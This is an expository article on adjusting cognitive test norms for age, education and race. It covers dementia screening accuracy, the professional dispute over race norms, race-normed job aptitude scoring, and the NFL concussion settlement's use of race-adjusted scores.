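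Norms can go out of date as the population changes. The American sample described in *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* (2021), for instance, matched the 2010 census, but the population has since grown older and spent longer in school. Wischmann and colleagues observe that such shifts change the distribution of raw scores, and therefore the proper raw cut-off, but don't affect adjusted scores as long as age and schooling still relate to performance in the same way. Adjusted norms should therefore last longer, though they too will go out of date if what students learn in twelve years of school changes.

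### When the trait is also a risk factor

The main technical objection to adjustment is that age and low education also make dementia more likely. In the Italian data behind Wischmann and colleagues' work, the prevalence of dementia roughly doubled with every five years of age and halved with each completed level of schooling. A low score from an 85-year-old is therefore stronger evidence of illness than the same score from a 60-year-old, yet adjustment treats it as weaker. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) likewise reports that among patients with the same MoCA score, older ones were more likely to have a diagnosis of cognitive impairment.

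Researchers usually measure the damage with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen impaired person scores lower than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Piccininni and colleagues worked out what adjustment does to it. In their model, age and schooling affect the test score directly and also affect the risk of illness. An adjusted score retains only the direct effect of the illness:

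AUC of the adjusted score = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here *d* is the number of residual standard deviations by which illness lowers a score, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given z-score. Wischmann and colleagues assume that mild cognitive impairment lowers MoCA scores by 5.1 points. With a residual standard deviation of 2.9 points, *d* is 1.76 and the AUC is 0.893.

Age and education affect raw scores in two ways. Impaired people tend to be older and less educated, which lowers their scores further and widens the gap between them and healthy people. But age and education also vary within each group, which spreads out the scores and makes the groups harder to tell apart. Adjustment removes both effects. It helps when a trait is unrelated to the illness, because such a trait only spreads out the scores. If the trait is a strong risk factor, adjustment usually makes the groups harder to tell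 apart. Using data on 198 Americans aged 60 or over, Piccininni and colleagues estimated that adjusting MMSE scores for age and education would lower the AUC by 0.017.

Venkatachalapathy and Smith (2025), in *Does Demographic Normalisation Improve the Accuracy of the MoCA and the MMSE*, checked this against actual diagnoses. They scored both tests with and without adjustment for age, sex and education, using several methods of adjustment, including tables and both straight-line and curved equations. They then compared how well each version separated healthy people from patients. For mild cognitive impairment, adjustment significantly lowered the AUC in 7 of 8 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.015. For early dementia, it significantly lowered the AUC in 3 of 8 comparisons and raised it in the rest, though not always significantly. They suggest that adjustment does more harm than good, but their results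 support a milder conclusion, since a fall of 0.01 means ranking one more pair of a patient and a healthy person in a hundred the wrong way round.

The diagnoses in such comparisons should be independent of the test scores. Doctors who rely on unadjusted tests will overdiagnose people with little schooling, and unadjusted scores will then look accurate when researchers check them against those diagnoses. Piccininni and colleagues avoided this problem by using diagnoses made without cognitive test scores.

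*Generalizable MRI normative modelling to detect age-inappropriate neurodegeneration* (2025) reports the opposite result for brain scans. Correcting measurements of brain regions for age and sex made them better at separating people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, raising the AUC from 0.81 to 0.86. This fits the theory if, as seems likely, the healthy people were of similar age to the patients. Age would then not help identify who was ill, and correcting for it would remove only noise.

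An adjusted score doesn't account for how common impairment is in the patient's group, as the two 72-year-olds who scored 21 show. In Wischmann and colleagues' model of the Italian population, among people in their early seventies without dementia, about 20% of those with 5 years of schooling have mild cognitive impairment, compared with fewer than 2% of those with 17 years. Bayes' rule combines these starting rates with how likely a score of 21 is with and without impairment. On these figures, the chance of mild impairment is about 6% for the first patient and 5% for the second, although their T-scores are 49 and 35. The second patient's score is much more surprising, but impairment is also much rarer in that group, which is why the two chances are so close.

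### What unadjusted scores do to the less schooled

Wischmann and colleagues also put the case for the other side. They simulated screening in 50,000 Italians aged 55 to 89, repeated the exercise 10,000 times, and found that raw MoCA scores separated people with mild impairment or dementia from healthy people better than adjusted scores did (an AUC of 0.947 against 0.923). They then chose cut-offs that would wrongly flag about 16% of healthy people overall, and looked at what happened within particular groups when the task was to detect mild impairment. Their results, restated as errors per hundred people, were:

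| Group | Impaired people missed, raw score | Impaired people missed, adjusted score | Healthy people wrongly flagged, raw score | Healthy people wrongly flagged, adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Aged 85–89, 5 years of education | 2 | 22 | 65 | 16 |
| Aged 55–59, 17 years of education | 70 | 23 | 1 | 16 |

Raw scores do better overall because most impaired people are old and have little schooling, and a raw cut-off catches nearly all of them. But it also flags two-thirds of the healthy people in that group and misses most of the impaired people who are younger and well educated. The patients are simulated, and the model assumes that illness lowers everyone's score by the same number of points. The direction of the result hardly depends on these details, though, because any single raw cut-off will wrongly flag more people in a group whose healthy members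 score low.

*Normative data of the Spanish version of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment* (2025) places a score of 25 above the 80th percentile for older Peruvians, so the test's original cut-off would flag at least four in five of them. The researchers would treat any score above 18 as normal.

Wischmann and colleagues regard the choice between raw and adjusted scores as one of values. In their view, raw scores suit someone who thinks a missed case is equally bad whoever the patient is, while adjusted scores suit someone who wants the same error rates for every group. Piccininni and colleagues add that flagging more old and less educated people could reduce inequality where a diagnosis brings care and money, or increase it where a diagnosis mainly brings stigma.

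At least for detection, clinicians can avoid part of the dilemma by using age and schooling twice, once to adjust the score and again to consider how common the illness is among people like the patient. Piccininni and colleagues agree that the best prediction would use age, education and the raw score together. In the Parkinson's study, adding demographic traits as predictors slightly raised the AUC for detecting any impairment, from 0.74 to 0.76.

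### Which traits to adjust for

Norms should adjust for a trait if it distorts the measurement, but not if it is part of what the clinician wants to measure. Illiteracy is a fairly clear distortion, because a person who never learned to read may struggle to list words by their first letter even if their brain is healthy. But a driving assessor needs to know if an 80-year-old has slow reactions, even when they are normal for that age.

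Age is harder to classify when testing for dementia. Piccininni and colleagues contrast two views of aging. The first is that some mental decline is a normal part of growing old, so a clinician should subtract it before looking for disease. The second is that any loss of function is worth detecting and perhaps treating, so subtracting it defeats the purpose of the test.

Education, too, combines two effects, because school gives people practice at test-like tasks and also seems to protect them against dementia. Years of schooling also don't reflect the quality of the school, which is a problem in premorbid equations as well. Gouse and colleagues had no measure of school quality and could only hope that people from one district had attended similar schools.

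## The dispute over race in clinical norms

On many cognitive tests, healthy Black Americans score lower on average than healthy White Americans. Manly, Byrd and colleagues (2004), in *Acculturation, Reading Level, and Neuropsychological Test Performance Among African American Elders*, report that in most studies the gap persists even when researchers match the groups on age, education, sex and income. Norms that adjust only for such traits therefore produce more false positives among Black patients, so some American norms also adjust for race. Supporters say race norms protect healthy people from a wrong diagnosis. Critics say these norms hide the causes of the gap and leave some impaired Black patients undiagnosed.

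The main professional bodies on both sides attribute the gap to environment rather than biology. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology lists poverty, unequal schooling and healthcare, discrimination, pollution and bias in the tests among the likely causes. The norms use race as a proxy for these causes, and the dispute is mostly about whether it is a good enough proxy.

### How race entered the norms

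Most American test norms don't adjust for race, and most come from predominantly White samples. According to *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players*, race norms have been part of neuropsychologists' training and practice since at least the 1990s. The 2004 revision of the Heaton norms, for example, has separate norms for African American and White adults. *Design of the think PHRESH longitudinal cohort study*, which describes a study of older Black adults, lists several other sources, including a series of Mayo Clinic norms.

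The NIH Toolbox is a set of computerized tests from the US National Institutes of Health. To get a fully corrected score, the examiner first chooses a conversion table based on the person's race or ethnicity, then enters the converted score in a formula.

Equations for premorbid IQ included race even earlier. In 1978 Wilson and colleagues predicted IQ from age, sex, race, education and occupation, which together explained 53% of the variance. The Oklahoma formula and the Barona equation of 1984 also include race. The Barona equation codes race as 1 for Black, 3 for White and 2 for anyone else, and multiplies that number by 4.71. It therefore predicts an IQ 9.4 points higher for a White adult than for an otherwise identical Black adult. If it predicts 109 for a White patient, it predicts 99.6 for a Black patient with the same background. If both now score 90, the White patient appears to have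 lost 19 points and the Black patient 9.6.

### What a race term does to a test score

*Performance of Regression-Based Norms for Cognitive Functioning of Persons With Multiple Sclerosis* gives equations for healthy adults in Manitoba, Canada, with and without race. On a timed test of matching symbols to digits, adding race raised the variance explained from about 15% to 21%. For people of the same age, sex and education, the predicted score was 1.84 scaled-score points higher in one racial group than in the other. The residuals had a standard deviation of 2.52 points, so the same raw score gives T-scores that differ by

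10 × 1.84 / 2.52 = 7.3 points

With a cut-off of 40, someone in the higher-scoring group with a T-score of 37 would count as impaired. Someone in the lower-scoring group with the same raw score and background would have a T-score of about 44 and count as healthy.

This adjustment reduces the number of healthy people in the lower-scoring group who are wrongly flagged, but it misses more of the group's impaired people. Suppose illness lowers everyone's score by 1.76 standard deviations, the figure that Wischmann and colleagues' assumptions give for the MoCA. If clinicians used norms from the higher-scoring group for everyone, they would wrongly flag 39% of the healthy people in the lower-scoring group and miss 7% of its impaired people. If they used the lower-scoring group's own norms, they would wrongly flag 16% and miss 22%. Norms from a mixed sample would give results in between.

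### The case for race norms

Without race norms, diagnosis rates can differ greatly between Black and White patients. In *Neurocognitive Function in HIV Infected Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy*, standard norms put 67% of 156 Black participants more than one standard deviation below the mean, compared with 17% of 381 White participants. Because HIV can affect the brain, some of these people may have been impaired, so the figures can't show how many were false positives.

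Clearer evidence comes from a 2011 study of healthy volunteers. Norman, Moore and colleagues gave 143 White and 103 African American adults two tests of memory and two of executive function, which covers skills such as self-control and switching between rules. Older published norms significantly overstated impairment among the African American participants. Age and other traits also affected African American participants' scores more strongly on most measures, so adding a constant for race to a single equation would not have been enough. Norman and colleagues instead wrote separate equations for the two groups, which made their impairment rates comparable.

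That last result was close to inevitable, as it was for Deist and colleagues' local norms. *Psychometric properties of the NIH Toolbox Cognition Battery composites in older adults* (2025), a review, describes a better check by Nitsch and colleagues, who applied existing norms to adults with a brain injury or stroke. White participants had higher uncorrected scores. After demographic correction, race was no longer significantly associated with vocabulary and reading scores, and was only minimally associated with memory, attention and speed scores. The correction therefore works on people outside the original sample. But removing a group difference doesn't make a test better at identifying people impaired by their injuries, and Norman and colleagues couldn't test whether their correction improved detection because their volunteers were healthy.

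Supporters can also cite *Ethnoracial disparities in cognition are associated with multiple socioeconomic status-stress pathways* (2021), which found the gap among young adults, who are very unlikely to have dementia. The paper concludes that clinicians need either race-based norms or, more importantly, a way to account for the disparity when they make a diagnosis. Even Manly and colleagues, who oppose separate norms, accept that such norms would probably reduce misdiagnosis among African Americans.

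### The objections

Race has no agreed definition, so it is hard to decide whose scores belong in the norms and which patients to compare with them. The Academy points out that people differ genetically more within racial groups than between them. Manly and colleagues ask which norms a clinician should use for someone of mixed heritage. About 10% of the people who described themselves as non-Hispanic Black in the New York project from which they drew their participants had been born in the Caribbean or Central America. Manly and colleagues limited their study to people born in the United States whose first language was English, but clinics also have to test patients who don't meet those criteria. Separate norms for every group that might need them would also require an impossible number of samples.

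Racial categories also work poorly as a correction outside the country where the norms were developed. The American norms used in Deist and colleagues' South African study already included a correction for race, yet they classed 40.8% of the healthy participants as impaired on a test of visual memory and 61.1% on a test of color naming. Race in the American data was evidently a poor proxy for these participants' schooling, language and experience of tests.

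Even within the United States, race norms apply a group average to individuals in very different circumstances. A Black patient who went to an excellent school gets the same allowance as one who went to a terrible school, and a White patient who went to a terrible school gets none. The allowance makes a false negative more likely for the well-schooled Black patient.

Critics also worry about how many impaired people race norms miss. The increase from 7% to 22% calculated earlier depends on the assumption that the gap in test scores between healthy people has nothing to do with brain disease. Undetected disease in the normative sample would make the norms too lenient, as Rubio-Guerra and colleagues found with amyloid. High blood pressure and diabetes, which can damage blood vessels in the brain, could have the same effect. In *Comparable performance of the NACC Uniform Data Set version 3*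 (2025), a study of 14,389 people at American Alzheimer's centers, 68% of African American participants had high blood pressure and 27% had diabetes, compared with 39% and 10% of White participants. These differences are a good reason not to assume that the whole gap is unrelated to disease, though they don't prove that vascular damage explains any of it.

Manly and colleagues object mainly that separate norms leave the score gap unexplained. A clinician can apply a race correction without learning about the patient's schooling, and a researcher can publish one without asking what caused the difference. Manly and colleagues warn that people often turn to genetic explanations when the cause is unknown.

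### Reading level and the quality of schooling

If race is mainly a proxy for poor schooling, the racial gap should shrink when researchers measure schooling properly. Years of education are an especially poor measure for people who grew up under segregation. In a University of Alabama at Birmingham news release, a researcher named Crowe describes the schools that older Alabamians attended in 40 counties. Some school years had fewer than 100 days and others about 180, and the year was on average 32 days shorter in Black schools. Over ten years, that difference adds up to 320 days, or nearly two 180-day school years.

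In a 2002 study, Manly's team used reading level as a measure of school quality. They gave cognitive tests to older Black and White people in northern Manhattan who did not have dementia. The two groups had the same average years of education, but the Black participants scored significantly lower on tests of memory, abstract reasoning, fluency and visuospatial skill. Each participant also read aloud a list of increasingly difficult words. After the researchers adjusted for reading scores, the racial differences remained significant only on a drawing task and a task of listing items from a category, such as animals.

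In the 2004 study, Manly and colleagues asked whether reading level also explained differences among Black people. The participants were 503 African Americans who averaged 76 years of age and 11.4 years of education. A doctor had judged them free of dementia without relying on their test scores. Their reading ranged from a third-grade level or below to beyond high school. The researchers also measured acculturation, meaning how far a person's habits and beliefs had moved from traditional African American culture toward those of the majority.

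The table shows the percentage of variance in some of the test scores that each trait explained on its own:

| Test | Reading level | Years of education | Acculturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing words by first letter | 40.1 | 21.6 | 3.0 |
| Explaining how two things are alike | 38.6 | 31.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming pictures | 31.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Learning a word list | 18.9 | 16.6 | 2.5 |
| Recalling the list later | 10.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |

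When the researchers analyzed all the traits together, along with age and sex, reading level was the strongest predictor on 8 of 13 measures. Years of education did not independently predict scores on 7 of them, and acculturation mattered only for drawing. Dotson et al. (2009) likewise cite several studies in which reading ability predicted cognitive scores better than years of education did.

These results support the proxy claim, but they can't show how much of the racial gap comes from schools. A reading test is a cognitive test, and clinicians use similar tests to estimate premorbid IQ. Adjusting for reading scores would therefore shrink a gap between almost any two groups, whatever its cause. Manly and colleagues acknowledge that reading scores also reflect general ability, books at home, the demands of a person's job and familiarity with tests. They planned to compare reading scores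 with school spending, teachers' salaries and the length of the school year, which would test the role of schools more directly.

Older evidence about schools supports the same conclusion. Manly and colleagues describe Klineberg's 1935 work on US Army recruits, in which Black recruits from northern schools had higher average scores than White recruits from southern schools. Black recruits' scores also rose with each year they had spent in northern cities. Families who moved north may have differed from those who stayed, but the northern Black recruits' higher average would be hard to explain if race itself determined the scores.

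Reading level has an advantage over race for clinical use because it describes the individual patient. But Dotson et al. cite an earlier study by Manly's team in which older people with low reading levels lost memory faster than those with high ones. Adjusting for reading level could therefore make impaired people harder to detect, just as adjusting for years of education can.

### Neighborhood deprivation and other substitutes

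Neighborhood deprivation, which researchers can look up from a patient's address, is another possible substitute for race. McCracken and Baughman (2024), in *The Area Deprivation Index (ADI), Continuing to Re-Think Race Corrections*, tested it in 237 patients with a diagnosed cognitive disorder, about three-quarters of them White and nearly a quarter Black. Deprivation explained 2.6% of the variance in attention scores, and race explained another 2.1%. For visuospatial scores, deprivation explained a nonsignificant 0.6%, and race explained another 4.6%. Neither was significantly associated with memory or language scores.

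Deprivation therefore did not replace race in this sample, but the sample may not have been a fair test. The patients were 69 on average, and a current address may say little about the school someone attended sixty years ago. All of them were also ill, so differences in their diseases could have obscured the effects of background.

Heart medicine offers a more encouraging example. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports that PREVENT, a score for predicting heart disease, replaced race with a measure of social deprivation and at least maintained its accuracy. It did so even though such measures are crude, often out of date, and describe areas rather than households. But researchers can check a heart-risk score against later heart attacks. Most studies of cognitive norms have no comparable outcome, so it is harder to tell whether a substitute for race is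 working.

Better data may help. *Introducing social determinants of health to the Alzheimer's Disease Research Center network* (2025) describes a new set of questions for the American Alzheimer's centers about transportation, socioeconomic status, social relationships, healthcare and discrimination. Better data are clearly needed, because *A world view*, a 2026 review, reports that only 36% of neuropsychological studies recorded participants' race or ethnicity and only 20% recorded the language of testing. The review also cites studies in which adding native language or race to norms improved diagnosis, so it doesn't treat the case against race norms as settled.

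Another approach is to look for tests on which healthy groups score alike. *Examining for race-associated differences on Sway Medical System balance and cognitive tests* (2025) compared Black and White student-athletes on a mobile test used for concussion. The groups showed no clinically meaningful differences in balance, reaction time, impulse control or how quickly they took in visual information, perhaps because these tasks depend less on schooling. They showed small to medium differences in memory. The approach is therefore less useful for dementia, since clinicians can't diagnose Alzheimer's disease with tests such as reaction time.

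Clinicians could also use one set of norms for everyone and judge decline against an estimate of the patient's own earlier ability. A reading test might provide a good estimate. Poor schooling tends to lower both the reading score and the scores it is used to predict, so comparing them partly corrects for schooling without using race. Little research has tested this approach, and it would be unreliable for patients whose dementia is severe enough to affect their reading.

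### Scoring the same people both ways

The most useful evidence would come from scoring the same people with and without race norms and checking which scores better identified those who were ill. Researchers have done something close to this in the Kaiser Healthy Aging and Diverse Life Experiences study (KHANDLE), with 717 Asian, Black, Latino and White adults with an average age of 77. They used participants' first test results to classify them as having no impairment, impairment in one area such as memory, or impairment in several areas. They then used a separate set of tests to track participants' memory and executive function over up to three annual visits.

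The researchers repeated the sorting with different norms. One set came from 8,313 people at Alzheimer's centers (84% White and 16% Black), and the other from 397 KHANDLE participants, a much more diverse group. In all four racial and ethnic groups, impairment categories based on the KHANDLE norms were more strongly associated with later memory decline. But the researchers found no clear difference between scores adjusted for age, sex, education and race and unadjusted scores.

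On this evidence, who was in the normative sample mattered more than whether the norms adjusted for background. Later decline is also a better check on the norms than a diagnosis based partly on the same tests. But the study can't isolate the effect of adjusting for race, because the adjusted scores corrected for all four traits at once. A benefit from adjusting for education could have hidden harm from adjusting for race, or the reverse.

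*Identification of amnestic mild cognitive impairment* (Rigby, Gregoire and colleagues, 2024) compared fully corrected and uncorrected NIH Toolbox scores in 80 Black and 78 White older adults. A panel of specialists who did not see the Toolbox results had judged 96 participants healthy and 62 mildly impaired, mainly in memory. The fully corrected scores classified 77.2% of participants correctly and the uncorrected scores 79.1%, but the difference was not significant.

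Both models took race into account, so this result doesn't show that race norms make no difference. One used race-corrected scores, and the other used uncorrected scores with race, age, sex and education as separate predictors. Rigby and colleagues also ran the models separately for each racial group, which amounts to another form of race-specific scoring. Among the 37 impaired Black participants, the corrected scores identified 59.5% and the uncorrected scores 70.3%, a difference of four people. The same gap would be worrying in a large study. Rigby and colleagues recommend the corrected scores for clinical use, though their results give little reason to prefer them.

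Tracking people over time avoids part of the problem. In the 2025 study of 14,389 people, White participants scored higher on most tests at the first visit, even though a larger share of the African American participants were cognitively normal (61% against 54%). But the tests measured change over time about equally well in both groups. A clinician who has a patient's earlier scores can compare new scores with them and may not need race norms to detect decline. Relying on earlier scores would require much more routine testing before anyone suspects illness.

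### What the professional bodies recommend

Professional bodies took up the question after a public dispute over dementia payments to retired American football players. UCSF's *‘Race Norming’ Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia* (2020) describes how some players lost claims after race-adjusted scoring. In 2021 the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology supported eliminating race as a variable in norms, but warned that simply deleting race, or comparing everyone with a White reference group, "will not suffice". It wants researchers to measure the social, economic, educational and healthcare inequities behind racial gaps in scores, work out how each affects scores, and remove bias from the tests themselves. It expects this to be slow and allows for temporary measures.

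In *A Joint Statement*, issued in June 2022, the Sports Neuropsychology Society and the National Academy of Neuropsychology call norms that include race "acceptable practice". They object to the phrase "race-based norms" because race is only one of several traits in the adjustment. They describe the adjustment as one way to account for social and cultural differences, and they leave the choice of norms to the clinician.

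The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Both sides attribute the gap to environment, call for better research, and rely on clinical judgment for now. The main difference is that only the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology says race should eventually be removed from the norms. Neither side gives clinicians much help with patients who need a diagnosis now. Relying on judgment is also optimistic, given that Lindsay found experienced clinicians no better than novices at estimating IQ. Clinicians could at least score a borderline patient with both sets of norms and report whether the conclusion changes.

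The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology promised to publish a more detailed paper after reviewing the evidence. Its *Official position papers and statements* include later work on test security and on observers at evaluations, but apparently no fuller statement on race norms. In *Beyond the cut-off*, two British doctors, Jerjes and Harding (2026), say they would rather improve a test, or adapt it to a patient's language and culture, than correct its scores afterward. If correction is necessary, they prefer to base it on measured traits such as literacy, and to report openly how it changes false positives and false negatives in each group. They consider race, treated as a biological trait, the least defensible basis for adjustment. Defenders of race norms could reply that they don't treat race as a biological trait, but the request for error rates still applies to them. Norman and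 colleagues studied healthy volunteers, so their data could supply only the false positives.

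## Race norms in hiring, injury payouts and disability ratings

Race norms raise the relative standing of people in a lower-scoring group. This helps them when they apply for jobs but hurts them when they claim compensation for brain damage, because they appear less impaired. Race norms on a US government aptitude test moved Black applicants up the list for jobs until Congress banned the practice in 1991. In the National Football League (NFL) concussion settlement, race norms made it harder for Black players to win payments for dementia.

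### Ranking job applicants within racial groups

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supports the state offices that refer job seekers to employers. From 1981 it scored its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of cognitive, perceptual and motor tests, within racial groups. An office converted each applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then used a table for the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or "other", which was mostly White and Asian) to convert each score to a percentile. Offices referred the applicants with the highest percentiles first.

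In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a White applicant with a raw score of 327 both received a percentile score of 70. In another, according to Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group, so they could easily assume that two people with a 70 had done equally well.

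Gottfredson explains the policy as a response to conflicting legal demands. Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below White applicants on the GATB. After a 1971 Supreme Court ruling, an employer whose test rejected more Black than White applicants had to prove that the test was job-related. But the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbade employers to treat applicants differently by race. Within-group scoring avoided unequal rejection rates by letting offices refer equal proportions of each group, but it scored applicants differently by race, and the Justice Department threatened to sue. In 1986 the Employment Service agreed to stop expanding the system until a scientific committee had reviewed it.

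### Two ways to count the errors

That committee, from the National Research Council, reported in 1989. It defended adjusting scores by race in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, but not because it thought the test underrated Black workers. A given score predicted about the same job performance whatever the applicant's race, and if anything slightly overpredicted the performance of Black workers.

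The committee was concerned that the test predicted job performance rather poorly for everyone, since its scores correlated only about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings. At that correlation, a one standard deviation gap in test scores implies a gap of only about 0.3 standard deviations in job performance. An employer who hires strictly by test score will therefore reject many more Black applicants than one who could rank people by how well they would do the job.

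The committee illustrated the problem with 136 carpenters who were already employed. It divided them into good and poor workers by their supervisors' ratings, and into passes and fails by their test scores, using arbitrary cut-offs for both:

| Type of error | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
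| People failing the test who were good workers | 11 of 22 (50%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| People passing the test who were poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The first two rows suggest that the test is unfair to Black carpenters. A good Black carpenter was over three times as likely to fail as a good White one, and a poor White carpenter was more likely to pass than a poor Black one. The last two rows, which cover the same people, suggest the opposite, because Black carpenters who passed were more likely than White ones to be poor workers.

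The committee gave more weight to the first two rows. It argued that the test's failings "should not fall more heavily" on groups already burdened by discrimination. It also calculated the effects of an adjustment. If offices used raw scores and referred the top 20% of majority applicants, they would refer only about 4% of minority applicants. Within-group percentiles would raise the minority figure to 20%, while the correlation between scores and job performance would fall from 0.22 to 0.20. Under less favorable assumptions, it would fall from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee thought this loss trivial when an employer takes one applicant in three, but more serious when there are ten or twenty good candidates for each job.

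The committee also described an adjustment that depends on how well the test works:

Points added = (1 − *r*²) × *m*

Here *m* is the gap between the groups' average scores and *r* is the correlation between test scores and job performance. With an *r* of 0.3, the adjustment removes 91% of the gap, almost as much as within-group scoring does. With a perfect test, it removes nothing. The adjustment shrinks as the test improves, so the case for adjusting scores depended on the test being a weak predictor of job performance.

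The committee did criticize the way offices reported scores, calling it deceptive because applicants didn't know that their percentiles came from different norms for different groups. It proposed giving employers both the applicant's percentile within a named group and the applicant's chance of being an above-average worker. Someone at the 16th percentile of all applicants would still have a 38% chance. It also suggested referring everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted ranking, which would give employers more people to consider without costing any applicant a referral because of the adjustment.

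Gottfredson objected that the committee had no technical reason to prefer the first two rows of the table. In her simulation of an adjustment for the Black carpenters, six of the eight good workers who had failed would pass, but so would 12 of the 24 poor workers who had failed. The share of Black carpenters whom the test classified correctly would fall from 71% to 58%, and 55% of those who passed would be poor workers. She added that the remedy didn't fit the problem, because the test's errors hurt low scorers of every race, while the adjustment would go to every Black and Hispanic applicant, and the highest scorers among them would be referred first.

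Gottfredson was right that statistics can't settle which error matters more. When groups differ in both test scores and job ratings, an imperfect test generally can't equalize all four rows at once. But this means there is no purely technical case for preferring the last two rows. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since there were only 45 Black carpenters and the committee acknowledged that supervisors' ratings might be biased. Gottfredson's charge that the committee disguised a political choice as science is partly fair. The committee claimed "scientific grounds" for the adjustment, though it also said that psychometrics alone could not decide the question.

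The committee's recommendation did not last long. Gottfredson describes how its definition of fairness entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When the language attracted public attention, the sponsors of the 1991 bill were already denying that their bill would create quotas, and they accepted a ban on adjusting scores by race, ethnicity or sex. The ban became law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but it applied to employment tests, so neuropsychologists could keep using race norms in clinics.

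### How the NFL settlement measured decline

The next major dispute concerned clinical norms that a legal settlement used to determine payments. Retired players had accused the NFL of hiding what it knew about the dangers of repeated concussions. The *Settlement Agreement* of June 2014 offered payments for several diagnoses, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The dispute over race concerned early dementia (Level 1.5) and moderate dementia (Level 2), two other diagnoses that depended heavily on cognitive tests. For players aged 60 to 64 at diagnosis, the average basic award was $290,000 for Level 1.5 and $580,000 for Level 2. A milder impairment, Level 1, entitled a player to more testing and treatment but no cash award.

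The tests were supposed to show decline, so the clinician first estimated the player's earlier ability. The agreement specified the TOPF, a word-reading test whose formulas can also include education, sex and race. The estimated IQ put the player in one of three bands. The clinician then converted 22 scores from tests of attention, executive function, memory, language and visual skills into T-scores, and compared them with the cut-offs for that band. For the six attention scores, the cut-offs were:

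| Estimated earlier IQ | T-scores needed for Level 1.5 | T-scores needed for Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | 4 below 35, or 3 below 35 including 2 below 30 | 3 below 30 |
| 90 to 109 | 3 below 35, or 2 below 35 including 1 below 30 | 2 below 30 |
| Above 110 | 3 below 37, including 2 below 35 | 3 below 35 |

A player had to meet the cut-offs in at least two of the five areas, and one of them had to be attention, executive function or memory. He also needed evidence of problems in daily life.

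The bands make sense in principle, because a man who was below average before he played football would probably have had some low scores anyway, so it takes more of them to show decline. But race could enter the calculation twice, in the estimate of earlier ability and in the T-scores, and both times it made a Black player look less impaired.

Adjusting for race can change a player's rating even when his test answers stay the same. Suppose his six attention T-scores, before any adjustment for race, are 32, 33, 34, 42, 44 and 46. If his estimated IQ is 92, he needs three scores below 35 for Level 1.5, and he has them. If a formula that includes race puts his IQ at 88, he needs four and drops to Level 1. If race norms also add seven points to each score, about the size of the difference in the Canadian equations for multiple sclerosis, his lowest score is 39 and he shows no impairment in attention.

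Using race in both steps also counts the same difference twice. Race-adjusted T-scores already compare a Black player with Black adults, whose average is lower, so a typical healthy Black adult should have a T-score of about 50. If the clinician also puts the player in the lowest band because of his race, he is judged by cut-offs meant for someone who would have scored below 50 even when healthy. Even a clinician who favors race norms therefore has reason not to use them in both steps.

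### Henry and Davenport

The agreement's drafters chose tests that had separate norms for White and African American adults, but the agreement did not require clinicians to use those norms. *Brief in Support of Motion for Relief Under Article XXVII* (2020), by the Black former players Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, describes a confidential guide that the NFL and the players' own lead lawyers wrote later, in 2017. The guide recommended "full demographic correction", which included race, or the Heaton norms. The brief is one side's account, but it quotes extensively from a ruling by the special masters, the officials who decided appeals.

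Davenport's case shows the effect of the norms most clearly, because both sides used the same raw scores. A physician in the settlement program examined him in November 2019 and did not use race norms. His scores met the cut-offs for Level 1.5 in executive function and Level 2 in language, and the claims administrator told him he would receive an award. The NFL appealed, recalculated his T-scores with the Heaton norms and argued that he showed no qualifying impairment in any area. The special masters noted that race norms changed one of his scores by "almost a full standard deviation", or nearly ten T-score points.

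Henry's case is harder to interpret. In 2017 a physician found that his scores met the cut-offs in three areas, but the administrator denied the claim because the clinician had used the wrong norms. In 2019 a second clinician adjusted his scores for age, education, sex and race and found no qualifying impairment. The evaluations were more than two years apart, so other things may have changed too. The second clinician wrote that the different comparison groups might explain some of the discrepancy.

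The NFL defended the Heaton norms as the industry standard, which reasonably described clinical practice at the time. Scoring without them would also have produced more false positives among Black players. But in the settlement, unlike in a clinic, a false positive cost the league money and a false negative left an injured player unpaid. The league was partly protected against false positives because players also had to show problems in daily life, whereas a player whose adjusted scores narrowly missed the cut-offs had little recourse.

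Rigid cut-offs made the effect of race norms worse, because without them a clinician who uses race norms can still diagnose dementia if the patient's history points to it. The special masters cited a test publisher's own manual, which warned that race norms could push minority patients' scores above a cut-off and so deny them services. Katherine Possin, a psychologist quoted by UCSF, objected to any "plug-and-play" formula. She wanted clinicians to consider changes in daily functioning, medical findings and social background, including literacy, quality of education and access to healthcare. Her proposal would probably produce better diagnoses, but it would give the two sides more to argue about in each claim.

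In August 2020 the special masters sent Davenport's case back so that the clinician could explain why he had not used race norms. They acknowledged that the norms increase false negatives but kept a presumption in favor of using them. Five days later, Henry and Davenport filed their brief and a separate class action, *Henry v. NFL* (2020), alleging racial discrimination.

### Rescoring the players

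Judge Anita Brody, who oversaw the settlement, dismissed the class action but ordered the parties to address the problem. In June 2021 the NFL promised to stop using race norms. The central rule of a proposed agreement that October barred race norms and race-based estimates, "whether Black or white" (Claims Journal, 2021). This ruled out the simplest solution, scoring everyone against the White norms. Brody approved the changes on March 4, 2022 (Dale, 2022, *Judge approves plan between NFL, players to eliminate racial bias*).

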